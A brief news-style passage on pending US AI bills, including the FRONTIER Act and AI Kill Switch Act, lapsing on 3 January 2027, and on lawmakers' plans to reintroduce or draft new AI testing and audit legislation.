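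All pending bills, including S. 2938, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless they become law first. The House Science Committee's approvals will lapse too, including its unanimous approval of the bill to write CAISI into law. Trahan could introduce her version in the new Congress without Obernolte. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would let states go further.
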